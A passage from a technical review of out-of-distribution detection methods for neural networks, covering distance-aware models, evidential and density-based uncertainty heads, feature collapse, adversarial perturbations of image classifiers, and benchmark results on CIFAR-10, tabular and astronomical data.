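Liu and colleagues observe that a network can greatly reduce the number of dimensions and still approximately preserve distances. They define distance on the data manifold, the set of meaningful inputs, rather than between raw pixels. Preserving these distances is possible if the manifold has few enough dimensions, but OOD inputs may lie outside it. If all training points have x₂ = 0, the encoder f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ preserves every distance between them but maps (0, 100) and (0, 0) to the same latent vector.

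The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) uses spectral normalization to limit the size of each layer's weights. In a residual network, which adds each block's output g(x) to its input x, this can give both upper and lower bounds on how much the network changes distances. If g changes distances by a factor of at most c, with c below 1, then by the triangle inequality x + g(x) changes them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. For ten blocks with c = 0.5, the factors multiply to between 0.001 and 58. If c = 1, the lower bound is zero.

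The argument holds only if the layer has a skip connection and keeps the number of dimensions constant. Without the skip connection, spectral normalization gives only the upper bound, because a ReLU can map many inputs to zero. Pooling and other steps that reduce the number of dimensions also break the lower bound. The later SNGP paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), presents spectral normalization as a simple way to meet the condition in practice and calls for more discussion of its role in high-dimensional learning.

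SNGP uses a Gaussian process as its last layer instead of a density. This layer predicts a distribution over scores whose variance rises towards 1 as z moves away from the training vectors. SNGP needs no OOD training data. However, Liu and colleagues approximate the Gaussian process with a finite number of cosine features to make it faster. Along any straight line in the latent space, a finite set of cosines eventually returns arbitrarily close to its earlier values. The approximate variance can therefore fall again very far from the training vectors, although this should be extremely rare with many features.

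Their formal definition of distance awareness has a separate weakness, because it requires uncertainty to increase with the average squared distance from the training data. If half the training points lie at −10 and half at 10, that average is 100 at the empty midpoint and 200 at either group. Read literally, the definition requires the model to be more certain at the midpoint than at the training points.

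### How a graph changes the far-data result

Stadler and colleagues derive the Graph Posterior Network from three axioms. The model averages each node's evidence with that of its neighbours. The first axiom is that, without the graph, a node's prediction should depend only on its own features, and features unlike the training data should raise its uncertainty. The second is that, with the graph, lower epistemic uncertainty at one node should lower it at neighbouring nodes. The third is that, also with the graph, aleatoric uncertainty should pass between neighbours and increase when they conflict.

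The far-data limit holds only before averaging, so a node's total evidence tends to zero only if the evidence at every node contributing to its average does too. The limit is therefore a better safeguard for a connected group of unfamiliar nodes than for a single one. This follows from the second axiom, which treats a link as evidence that two nodes are alike. That assumption would be harmful if a fraudulent account were linked to many honest ones.

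Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks*, still spread evidence but do not estimate density. They attach a small network to a pretrained graph classifier and train it to predict the total evidence. When trained with the expected cross-entropy alone, this network tended to assign high evidence to both familiar and unfamiliar nodes, so they added two regularization terms.

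Their concentrations are αₖ = (K + e) · p̃ₖ, where e is the evidence and p̃ₖ is the classifier's probability for class k. If e falls to zero, vacuity rises to 1, but the predicted probabilities stay the same. A node with p̃ₖ = 0.99 keeps that prediction with no evidence, whereas a Posterior Network would return to the uniform distribution.

### Guarantees that hold only for the training distribution

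Two results from 2026 apply to evidential models, but neither bounds their confidence on OOD inputs. In the first, Theorem 3.2 of Carlotti and colleagues, the model's Dirichlet concentrates on the true label probabilities at points drawn from the training distribution. This holds if the estimates of p(x) and P(y | x) are consistent, meaning that they converge to the true values as the number of training examples n grows.

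This is because the evidence, n · p(x), grows without limit as the number of training examples n increases, wherever p(x) is positive. At a density of 0.001, the evidence is 1 with 1,000 examples and 1,000 with a million. A count should grow with the data in this way, but the standard evidential loss does not produce this behaviour.

For an OOD input with a true density of zero, the same assumptions do not guarantee that the evidence vanishes. A consistent estimate of p(x) tends to zero there, but the formula multiplies it by n. If the estimate shrinks like 1/√n, the evidence grows like √n, from 100 with 10,000 examples to 1,000 with a million. The evidence vanishes only if the estimate shrinks faster than 1/n, which consistency does not ensure. The theorem also does not specify a level of evidence for any finite n, and Carlotti and colleagues leave finite-sample guarantees to future work.

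Nor does it directly cover their CIFAR-10 model, whose standardized log-densities no longer give an estimate of p(x).

Tang and colleagues do give a finite-sample result for their variational version of evidential deep learning, but it concerns the average loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on new data from the training distribution is at most the training loss plus two terms. The first is of the order of

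C · (1/u − 1) · R · √K · (product of the layers' weight norms) / √n.

Here u is the lowest vacuity the model is allowed to output, R is the largest permitted input length, and C depends on the prior and the penalty weight. The other term is 3B · √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where B is the largest possible loss. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, this term is about 0.018 · B.

The larger term makes the bound uninformative at realistic sizes. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, pixels between 0 and 1, their penalty weight of 0.5 and a minimum vacuity of 0.1, that term is about 250 even if every weight norm is 1, but the squared error between a label and a prediction cannot exceed 2.

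With the conventional prior, the bound in Tang and colleagues' formula grows roughly as K^1.5, where K is the number of classes, although they suggest that it reaches its minimum as K grows. Their argument for adding 1 to the evidence also depends on their requirement that every prior parameter be at least 1. The bound is then lowest at 1, the smallest value they allow.

Even a tight bound of this kind would not constrain a model's predictions on OOD inputs, because those inputs contribute nothing to an average over the training distribution. A model can have a low expected loss and still be certain about every OOD input. The bound also assumes that inputs have a maximum norm, so it does not cover the limit in which inputs move infinitely far from the training data.

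| Method | Inputs covered | Main assumptions | Conclusion | OOD training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Posterior Network | Almost every ray, in the limit | Piecewise affine encoder that does not stand still; density with bounded derivatives | Evidence tends to zero | No |
| Gaussian mixtures on the input | Every point in a chosen ball; every point beyond a calculated distance | For the distance, OOD components wider than training components | Explicit upper bound on confidence | Yes |
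| Interval bounds | Small pixel changes around a chosen image | Intervals narrow enough to be useful | Explicit upper bound on confidence | Yes |
| ProoD | The same, plus rays in the limit | For the limit, negative output weights and a last hidden layer that does not stand still | Explicit bound nearby; uniform prediction in the limit | Yes |
| SNGP | Inputs on which the encoder preserves distances | Two-sided Lipschitz encoder; exact Gaussian process | Variance rises with latent distance | No |
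| Graph Posterior Network | Almost every ray in a node's own features, in the limit | As for the Natural Posterior Network | Evidence before averaging tends to zero | No |
| DIP-EDL | Points from the training distribution, as n grows | Consistent estimates of density and labels | Dirichlet concentrates on the true label probabilities | No |
| Variational evidential learning | The training distribution, on average | Bounded inputs, evidence and loss | Upper bound on expected loss | No |

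## Why can an unfamiliar input still receive high evidence?

The far-data theorem does not restrict the evidence for ordinary inputs, so a photograph with normal pixel values can get high evidence even if it shows an object absent from the training data. If the photograph's latent vector lies among those of the training examples, the encoder has removed whatever made the input unfamiliar. The vector may instead lie in an empty region where the fitted density is too high. Someone may also have deliberately altered the image to reach a region of high evidence.

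### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

An encoder can map an unfamiliar input to the same features as familiar ones. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues call this feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021). They illustrate it with two round clusters of training points in a plane, surrounded by a grid of unrelated points. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane onto a line and placed a point from outside both clusters on top of one of the classes. No density fitted to these features can separate that point from the class.

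Training can cause this, as in Charpentier and colleagues' example of a shape classifier that ignores colour. Suppose each input has a shape coordinate and a colour coordinate, both normally distributed within each class. Shape has a mean of −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Colour has a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The encoder computes z = shape + w · colour.

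Reducing w from 0.5 to 0 lowers each class's standard deviation in the latent space from 0.51 to 0.1 and raises its peak density from 0.78 to 3.99. Dropping colour in this way makes the classes easier to separate and raises the evidence at most training points, which lowers the training loss. But an object with a colour value of 10 then gets the same evidence as an otherwise identical object with a colour value of 0. At w = 0.5, the two would be 5 units apart in the latent space, or about ten standard deviations.

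In deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of learned features, van Amersfoort and colleagues found a similar incentive in the training objective. Once the model fits the data, the objective is mainly a penalty equal to the logarithm of a determinant. This penalty shrinks as the features of the training points move together. For two points whose features have similarity k, with a noise variance of 0.01, the determinant is 1.01² − k². Its logarithm is 0.01 at k = 0.1 and −3.2 at k = 0.99. The encoder can therefore lower the penalty by mapping inputs to similar features. A Posterior Network has a different loss, but it can also lower it by packing the examples of a class together.

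Charpentier and colleagues defend such blind spots by defining OOD relative to the task. That definition suits a familiar shape in a new colour, but it is harder to defend for a new kind of object. A network that separates cats from cows may need only the animal's size. If it encodes only size, it assigns a horse high evidence for "cow", although neither label is correct. The horse is unfamiliar even relative to the task, but training did not require the encoder to represent the difference between horses and cows.

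### Keeping more of the input in the features

One remedy is to make the encoder approximately preserve distances, using skip connections and spectral normalization. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested this on two existing deep kernel methods, trained on CIFAR-10 with street-view house numbers as OOD inputs. Without the constraint, one method had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, and the other 0.876. With the constraint, their AUROCs rose to 0.959 and 0.958. The method that scored at chance still classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so high accuracy does not show that the features have kept enough information to detect OOD inputs.

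The unconstrained models used a VGG-19 network and the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint. The Wide ResNet also raised accuracy by about two percentage points and may account for part of the improvement in detection.

Two of their design choices are relevant to density heads. They removed a layer that compressed the features to 25 dimensions, because it increased the risk of collapse, and used all 640 features. A Posterior Network compresses its features to six dimensions by default. They also extended spectral normalization to the batch normalization layers. These layers could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained networks, so normalizing only the convolutions leaves the encoder much less smooth than intended.

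Another remedy is to use features from an earlier layer, where the network has discarded less information. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested this together with the effect of tighter clusters. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and combined features from an early stage, which represent texture and colour, with features from the last stage. The detector measured how far an image's features were from the nearest class mean using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the data in each direction. A small network, trained on CIFAR-10 images, noise and 5,000 house-number images, then combined this distance with two other scores.

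Some versions also used CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each feature vector towards its class mean. It increased the ratio of between-class distance to within-class spread from 2.5 to 7.5. The OOD test sets were other house-number images, 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no close counterpart in CIFAR-10, and noise.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 classes | Average AUROC, including noise |
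|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, with CenterLoss | 93.4% | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| Both stages, without CenterLoss | 93.1% | 0.937 | 0.908 | 0.948 |
| Last stage only, with CenterLoss | 93.5% | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.927 |

Tighter clusters slightly improved accuracy but made detection worse. But the differences are small, and each row comes from a single training run. When Ray repeated the first version with five random seeds, its average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085, compared with a difference of 0.0117 between the first two rows. The CIFAR-100 result is better supported, because the difference is about three times the standard deviation between seeds and the detector had not trained on any CIFAR-100 images.

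The early features improved detection of house numbers but not of the CIFAR-100 classes. This makes sense because house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in texture and colour, while CIFAR-100 images are similar photographs that differ mainly in content. Early features therefore help detect a change of colour but may not help detect the horse. They can also raise false alarms when colour is irrelevant to the task, which the task-dependent definition was meant to avoid.

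### Densities that reward smooth images

Before researchers fitted densities to learned features, they tried to detect OOD images with densities fitted to pixels. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues attributed this failure to flows learning mostly how neighbouring pixels relate, rather than what the image shows.

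A simplified model shows how much smoothness can raise an image's log-density. Suppose a flow predicts each pixel value from its neighbour, with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 0.1. A value that differs from its neighbour by d contributes −d²/0.02 to the log-density, plus a constant. The d² term is −0.5 per value in a textured photograph with typical differences of 0.1, and −0.125 in a smoother image with differences of 0.05. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this makes the smoother image's log-density 1,152 higher. A plain grey square would have an even higher log-density because its neighbouring values don't differ at all.

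High dimensions cause a related problem even when the density is exact. In a 16-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density is far higher at the centre than at a typical training point, so an unfamiliar input that lands at the centre gets more evidence than nearly every training example. Nalisnick and colleagues responded with a typicality test, which flags inputs whose log-density is unusually high or low. A posterior network would need this as a separate check, because its evidence always rises with the density.

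### The same data in different coordinates

A better density model would not entirely solve the problem. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) assume that rewriting data in an equivalent form should not change which items count as outliers. An invertible change of coordinates loses no information, but it can completely change how points rank by density. Density falls where the change spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

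If a quantity x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, small values are rare. One could equally well record x² or x⁴, since either determines x.

| x | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

The first item has the lowest density of the three when measured by x, the same density as the others when measured by x², and the highest when measured by x⁴. Every density in the table is exact, so more data or a larger model would not help us choose between these rankings.

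Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a strictly positive density and any continuous score bounded below by a positive number, some invertible map makes the density at every point equal that score. The typicality test does not help either, because after a change of coordinates that makes the distribution uniform, as x² does here, every point is equally typical.

Knowing the shape of the whole distribution does not help either. In two or more dimensions, a map can swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The map first makes the distribution uniform, then rotates a small region around the midpoint of the two points. The rotation is half a turn at the points' distance from the midpoint and decreases to zero further out. Undoing the first step then restores the original distribution, with the two points exchanged. An encoder whose outputs follow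 a perfect Gaussian could therefore still place an outlier near the centre.

In a less abstract example, they draw 15,625 pixels, nearly all in shades of black and about one in a thousand white. To a person, the white pixels are clearly the odd ones out. But the black pixels are spread over a volume of 1,000 in colour space and the white pixels over a volume of 1, so both have a density of about 0.001. The only pixels with a lower density are a few in a particular dark grey that the eye can hardly distinguish from black.

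They favour dividing the density by a second one, fitted to or chosen for background data. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If the background in the table is uniform in x, the ratio at x = 0.1 is 0.2/1 = 0.2. In terms of x⁴, the background density is 250, and the ratio is 50/250 = 0.2. But someone has to choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed. Meinke and Hein take this approach with two Gaussian mixtures, one fitted to training images and one to other images.

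In a posterior network, the constant prior amounts to a uniform background over the latent space. This background can be very uneven over the input space, and the encoder determines how uneven.

### What a learned latent space avoids

Charpentier and colleagues chose a small learned space partly to avoid the failures seen on raw images, and they take their model's strong OOD detection scores as evidence that this works. The argument is convincing for pixel statistics. An encoder trained to recognize objects needs little information about the exact difference between neighbouring pixels, so a smooth image no longer gains a small amount of log-density at each of its 3,072 input values. Fewer dimensions also reduce the gap in density between the centre of a cluster and its typical points.

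The dependence on coordinates remains, however. Le Lan and Dinh extend their argument to low-dimensional representations that contain only task-relevant information. Good scores on particular test sets do not refute this, because they show only that the encoders happened to learn suitable coordinates for those OOD inputs.

An unfamiliar input can receive high evidence if the encoder compresses the gap between classes. Suppose the latent space has one dimension, where one class fills the interval from 0 to 1 evenly and another fills the interval from 4 to 5, and the fitted density leaves 1% of its probability in the gap. The density is then 0.495 in each class and 0.0033 in the gap, so an unfamiliar input in the gap gets about 150 times less evidence than a training example. Suppose a different encoder produces the same two intervals but compresses the gap from a length of 3 to 0.01. If the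 gap still holds 1% of the probability, the density there is 1, twice as high as in either class. Both encoders separate the two classes perfectly, and a loss computed on the training examples gives no direct reason to prefer the first.

Scaling every region equally would not change the ranking, but deep networks generally stretch some regions more than others. A distance-preserving encoder limits this unevenness, so it also reduces the dependence on coordinates. Unlike a density ratio, it needs no background distribution, but it assumes that distances between inputs are meaningful.

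### Errors that the training data hide

Even with suitable coordinates, a flow can put too much probability in an empty region with little effect on its fit to the training data. Suppose a flow moves 0.1% of its probability from the training data to an empty region with a volume of 0.01. The average log-density of the training examples falls by only about 0.001. But with a certainty budget of 5,000, the evidence in that region averages 5,000 × 0.001/0.01 = 500. In a ten-class problem, an input with that much evidence would have a vacuity of about 0.02.

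Flows in learned spaces do not fit the data exactly, as a study in particle physics shows. Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026), in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, trained a network on simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions, to map each jet to four numbers. They fitted flows to 100,000 jets of one kind and tested whether new jets of the same kind could have come from the fitted density. The test began to reject a single flow at about 2,000 new jets. It did not reject ensembles of flows until about 10,000, but by 20,000 it rejected even an ensemble of 128.

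The flows had visible errors around sharp peaks in the data. Varying the weights of the flows in the ensemble was meant to represent the uncertainty of the fit, but it did not cover these errors. Gaussian mixtures with at least 256 components did better, passing the test up to 20,000 new jets, but only when the test allowed for uncertainty in all their parameters. When the test treated the fitted mixture as exact, it began to reject the mixture before 10,000 jets, at least as early as it rejected the ensembles of flows. The mixtures therefore did better mainly because their uncertainty estimates covered their errors better.

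The flows could still be good OOD detectors, since any density fitted to a finite sample eventually fails such a test. Badaracco and colleagues show that a very powerful test can detect an average log-density error of roughly one divided by the number of test examples. With 2,000 examples, that is 0.0005, far too small to affect the ranking of most inputs. But in the earlier example, an error of only 0.001 gave an empty region evidence of 500. A test on familiar data averages over places where data occur, so it provides very little information about evidence elsewhere.

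*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) provides a more direct comparison of two ways to detect robot failures, such as a misplaced cup. Its main network tracks the objects in a scene and predicts where they will move, and a large prediction error signals a failure. An alternative version fits a flow to the network's latent vectors and uses low likelihood as the signal. Both versions were trained only on successful demonstrations. The table gives averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. The Matthews correlation coefficient, here multiplied by 100, is 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect detection.

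| Task | Score | Prediction error | Latent flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting waste | Failures detected | 81.8% (5.3) | 70.2% (6.7) |
| Sorting waste | Matthews correlation | 53.1 (1.9) | 45.1 (3.7) |
| Sorting waste | AUPR | 49.7 (4.0) | 48.6 (6.7) |
| Setting a table | Failures detected | 83.6% (6.9) | 87.2% (3.5) |
| Setting a table | Matthews correlation | 73.1 (6.6) | 72.9 (9.2) |
| Setting a table | AUPR | 80.0 (7.3) | 78.2 (11.7) |

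The flow did clearly worse than prediction error at sorting waste and tied with it at setting a table. The two had similar AUPR on both tasks, so they ranked the scenes about equally well. Much of the flow's disadvantage in waste sorting may therefore come from where the alarm threshold fell. The flow's AUPR also varied more between seeds, which Rolland and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of fitting a flow to complex latent vectors. It may also be because they trained the model end to end to maximize the likelihood of its latent vectors. An encoder can raise that likelihood by packing the vectors together, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the density was badly fitted or the features collapsed.

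A density model could also estimate where its own density is unreliable. Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Don't Flow*, train two kinds of flow to do this. One learns a distribution over its weights, and this uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, as a statistical error should. The other learns an uncertainty for errors that more data of the same kind would not remove, which requires the true density or a good approximation to it. They tested both on a two-dimensional toy problem and on simulated particle collisions, but not on OOD detection. A density head could use such an estimate to lower the evidence wherever the density is uncertain, provided that the uncertainty estimate is itself reliable far from the training data.

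### Deliberate changes to an input

An attacker can slightly change an input so that both the classifier's prediction and its uncertainty estimate are wrong. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested a Posterior Network, a Prior Network, an evidential network and a Dirichlet model trained to imitate an ensemble, using two image datasets and two datasets of measurements. Their main attack changes an input in several steps, each in the direction that most increases the classification loss, and keeps the total change below a fixed length.

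None of the four models resisted these attacks. In one example, the original image was correctly classified as a frog, but slightly altered versions were classified as a deer or a bird. The total concentration for the altered images was about as high as for the original, or higher, even though the attack was designed only to change the label and did not take uncertainty into account.

Low uncertainty also stopped being a reliable sign of a correct prediction. For the Posterior Network on CIFAR-10, the AUPR for separating correct from wrong predictions fell from 98.7 on clean images to 56.2 for changes of length 0.2 and 7.8 for changes of length 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.5 is typically about 0.009 per value, which a person would hardly notice. The fall in AUPR exaggerates how much the ranking worsened, because a successful attack leaves fewer correct predictions,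 and the AUPR falls with their share even if the uncertainty ranks images as well as before.

Kopetzki and colleagues had expected the models to recognize altered images as OOD, since such images do not occur naturally. But detection did not improve enough to make up for the lost accuracy. The Posterior Network did better against a weaker, single-step attack and against large changes to tabular data. They suggest that density estimation works better on such data. They also designed attacks on the uncertainty estimates, which can raise confidence in an OOD input or lower it for a familiar one.

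If an attacker alters an image slightly so that the encoder maps it into the middle of the wrong class, even a perfect latent density assigns it high evidence. The density head cannot prevent this on its own, because it receives only the latent vector. The failure resembles feature collapse, except that the encoder is too sensitive to a small change rather than insensitive to a large one.

Limiting how much the encoder can stretch a change in its input makes such attacks harder. Suppose it can stretch a change by a factor of at most 2, so that an attack of length 0.5 moves the latent vector by at most 1. If a class has a standard Gaussian density, an OOD input 5 units from the centre can get no closer than 4 units, which raises its evidence at most about 90-fold. The limit protects much less when training has packed each class tightly. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, an input 1 unit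 away can reach the centre, which raises its evidence about 270,000-fold.

Kopetzki and colleagues also tried training on attacked or noisy inputs. Training on label attacks made the class predictions more robust. The Prior Network was slightly more robust to label attacks even before this training, perhaps because it had trained on OOD examples. To obtain guarantees, they used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the predictions. It works with any of the four models but is slower than a single pass.

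The interval bounds and ProoD offer guarantees in a single pass, but they require OOD images for training. A Posterior Network could serve as ProoD's classifier, and ProoD's small discriminator would then limit the predicted probabilities around a given image. The discriminator would not limit the evidence, so a system that uses vacuity to decide when to ask a person for help would still be vulnerable to attack.

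## How well do these heads detect OOD inputs in tests?

In 2020, the Posterior Network detected OOD inputs in tabular data far better than competing methods. Its lead was much smaller on photographs, and it came last of 24 models on ImageNet in a November 2026 benchmark. These results depend heavily on the encoder, the OOD inputs and how the testers scored the competing methods.

### The original tests on measurements

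Charpentier and colleagues tested the Posterior Network on two tabular datasets and two image datasets. They made five random splits of each dataset, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Their detection score for the Posterior Network was the total concentration α₀. Ensembles and dropout networks do not output a Dirichlet distribution, so their score was how little the probability of the predicted class varied across ten samples. The researchers calculated all AUPR figures with in-distribution inputs as the positive class.

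The Posterior Network detected OOD inputs much better than the other methods on Sensorless Drive, a dataset of 58,509 examples, each with 49 measurements of a motor's current, divided into 11 classes. Charpentier and colleagues left two classes out of training and used them as OOD inputs. The Posterior Network's AUPR was 88.7, compared with 50.6 for an ensemble, 40.6 for dropout and 38.1 for the better of two Prior Networks, whose only OOD training data was random noise. The ensemble classified more accurately than the Posterior Network (99.4% against 98.0%), so poor classification does not explain its poor detection.

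Part of this lead may come from inputs outside the training range. Charpentier and colleagues rescaled each measurement to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest training values, and they note that test inputs can fall outside that range. Such inputs are closer than photographs with ordinary pixel values to the case the far-data theorem covers.

They also changed one part of the model at a time. The table adds results for Segment, a smaller dataset of 2,310 image patches with 18 measurements each. They used the patches of sky as OOD inputs.

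| Version | Sensorless Drive: accuracy | Sensorless Drive: AUPR | Segment: accuracy | Segment: AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, trained jointly | 98.0% | 88.7 | 96.5% | 98.1 |
| No flow | 55.4% | 31.2 | 93.1% | 35.5 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy loss | 96.6% | 82.6 | 93.9% | 95.9 |
| Encoder first, then flow | 98.4% | 71.8 | 93.9% | 99.9 |
| Encoder first, no batch normalization | 15.1% | 56.7 | 18.9% | 58.4 |
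| Ensemble | 99.4% | 50.6 | 97.3% | 58.1 |

Removing the flow reduced detection most. On Sensorless Drive it also ruined the classifier, so that result does not isolate the density's contribution. The effect is clearer on Segment, where accuracy fell by only about three percentage points but AUPR fell from 98.1 to 35.5.

Replacing the loss with ordinary cross-entropy cost much less, which suggests that most of the signal comes from the density.

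Training the encoder first and the flow afterwards, rather than both jointly, lowered AUPR by 17 points on Sensorless Drive but raised it slightly on Segment. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that joint training is generally better, though the Segment result doesn't support this. Sequential training failed entirely without batch normalization.

The size of the latent space also affected performance. Charpentier and colleagues tried 2, 6, 10 and 32 dimensions, and performance dropped at 32 on all four datasets. Two dimensions were enough for Segment, while the other datasets needed 6 or 10. The Natural Posterior Network did better with 16 or 32 dimensions than with 4. Its separate decoder and the extra training stages for its flow may have helped.

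Adding flow layers did not reliably improve detection. On Sensorless Drive, AUPR was 98.0 with two radial layers, 88.7 with six and 87.9 with ten. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD inputs, AUPR was 69.3, 72.8 and 71.0 for the same layer counts. Mixtures of Gaussians reached at most 56.3 on that test.

### Photographs and the out-of-domain test

With a VGG16 encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the Posterior Network detected images of street-view house numbers as OOD with an AUPR of 77.7, compared with 53.6 for dropout and 49.4 for the better Prior Network. Its score rose to 99.3 on the out-of-domain test, which leaves pixel values unscaled, between 0 and 255. The Natural Posterior Network also scored higher on the out-of-domain test, with 94.9 against 77.8 on the ordinary test.

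The near-perfect scores come from the case closest to the one in the far-data theorem, because multiplying every pixel by 255 moves the image along a ray to δ = 255. Checking for pixel values above 1 would also detect these inputs.

The test does expose a serious fault in other models. With a small convolutional encoder, one of the Prior Networks scored 17.76. To interpret this number, let π be the share of in-distribution images in the test, which is also roughly the AUPR of random guessing. If a detector ranks every OOD image as more familiar than every in-distribution image, its precision after finding a fraction t of the in-distribution images is πt/(πt + 1 − π). Averaging this over t from 0 to 1 gives

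1 + ((1 − π)/π) · ln(1 − π).

The test split has 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the standard test set of house numbers has 26,032, so CIFAR-10 makes up a fraction π = 0.3155 of the total. Guessing would therefore score about 31.6, and the worst possible ranking would score 17.76. The Prior Network was thus more confident about practically every unscaled house number than about any CIFAR-10 image. This kind of preprocessing mistake could easily happen in practice, and the Posterior Network would detect it.

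Charpentier and colleagues compared four encoders on CIFAR-10, again with images of house numbers as OOD inputs. The choice of encoder affected results on the ordinary test much more than on the out-of-domain test.

| Encoder | Accuracy | AUPR by evidence | AUPR by highest class probability | Out-of-domain AUPR by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 78.6% | 57.7 | 72.2 | 100.0 |
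| AlexNet | 80.8% | 67.1 | 73.4 | 99.6 |
| VGG16 | 84.9% | 77.7 | 80.2 | 99.3 |
| ResNet | 87.9% | 72.3 | 79.9 | 99.9 |

Across the four encoders, detection scores based on evidence varied by 20 points on the ordinary test and by less than one point on the out-of-domain test. The most accurate encoder was not the best at detecting house numbers. With all four encoders, the highest predicted class probability detected house numbers better than the evidence did, although the evidence is the output meant to signal unfamiliar inputs.

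Charpentier and colleagues scored ensembles by variance, which also favoured the Posterior Network on photographs. In another test with VGG16 and a larger share of CIFAR-10 for training, the Posterior Network scored 75.6 by evidence and an ensemble scored 75.1 by variance. But the ensemble scored 80.1 by its highest mean probability, above either of the Posterior Network's scores. With the small convolutional encoder, switching from variance to highest mean probability raised the ensemble from 55.2 to 77.8, while the Posterior Network reached 72.8. On Sensorless Drive, the ensemble scored only 50.0 by its highest probability, so the Posterior Network's lead on that dataset does not depend on how the ensemble is scored.

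The Posterior Network and the ensemble scored similarly on MNIST. The Posterior Network had an AUPR of 94.6 for Japanese characters and 97.2 for clothing, compared with 96.5 and 96.8 for the ensemble. Charpentier and colleagues also corrupted CIFAR-10 images in 15 ways at five levels of severity. As the corruption worsened, the Posterior Network's average α₀ fell more than the confidence of any other model, which is the desired response.

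### A comparison with newer density-based heads

In 2026, Carlotti and colleagues compared the Posterior Network with their own method, DIP-EDL, and several others. The table shows the average AUROC over four runs. The Omniglot characters come from many alphabets.

| Method | MNIST vs Japanese characters | MNIST vs Omniglot | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
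| Posterior Network | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.912 | 0.920 | 0.752 | 0.759 |
| DAEDL | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.861 | 0.832 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.907 |
| DIP-EDL | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.900 |

On MNIST, every method detected most OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, the Posterior Network did much worse than the deep ensemble and DIP-EDL, and DAEDL fell in between.

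But the methods used different encoders. DIP-EDL and the ensemble used a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and reached accuracies of 95.0% and 96.1%. The Posterior Network and DAEDL used the encoders from their published code and reached 81.7% and 88.8%. Carlotti and colleagues were also testing their own method, and developers usually have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from the head.

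A Brier score also measured how close the predictions on OOD images were to uniform. On Japanese characters, the Posterior Network scored 0.49, the same error as giving one digit a probability of 0.77 and dividing the rest equally among the other nine. The equivalent probability was 0.84 for the ensemble, 0.19 for DAEDL and 0.13 for DIP-EDL. The Posterior Network separated these characters well from in-distribution digits, with an AUROC of 0.960, but its predictions did not return to the uniform prior. For house numbers, the equivalent probability was 0.75 for the Posterior Network, 0.71 for the ensemble and 0.42 for DIP-EDL.

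Carlotti and colleagues removed components of DIP-EDL to find out which one detects OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, removing the density lowered AUROC to 0.504 for CIFAR-100 and 0.501 for house numbers. Removing the classifier's predictions lowered accuracy to 10%, but AUROC stayed at 0.900 and 0.969, so detection came entirely from the density. The density still used features from the trained classifier, so these results don't show that detection would work without training the classifier.

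### Stars among galaxies and quasars

Carlotti and colleagues also ran the methods on the LAMOST spectra, with stars as OOD inputs. Astronomers who sort survey objects into galaxies and quasars need to detect objects that are neither.

The Posterior Network's AUROC was 0.532, close to chance, compared with 0.679 for DIP-EDL and 0.743 for the deep ensemble. The Posterior Network also failed as a classifier. Its accuracy was 73.3%, while always answering "quasar" would have given about 77%. Its predictions for stars were close to uniform, which is appropriate for an unfamiliar input, but its predictions for galaxies and quasars were nearly as uncertain.

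The comparison was again uneven because DIP-EDL and the ensemble used a convolutional network designed for spectra, while the Posterior Network used a linear encoder, as its authors had not published an encoder for this kind of data. Dropout performed poorly even with the same convolutional network as DIP-EDL. Its AUROC was 0.497, and its accuracy varied widely between runs.

These failures would not have shown up in AUPR. Carlotti and colleagues count OOD inputs as positives, and the OOD inputs, which were stars, made up nearly all the test spectra. Every method therefore had an AUPR of at least 0.988, including those that detected nothing.

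### A common encoder for every method

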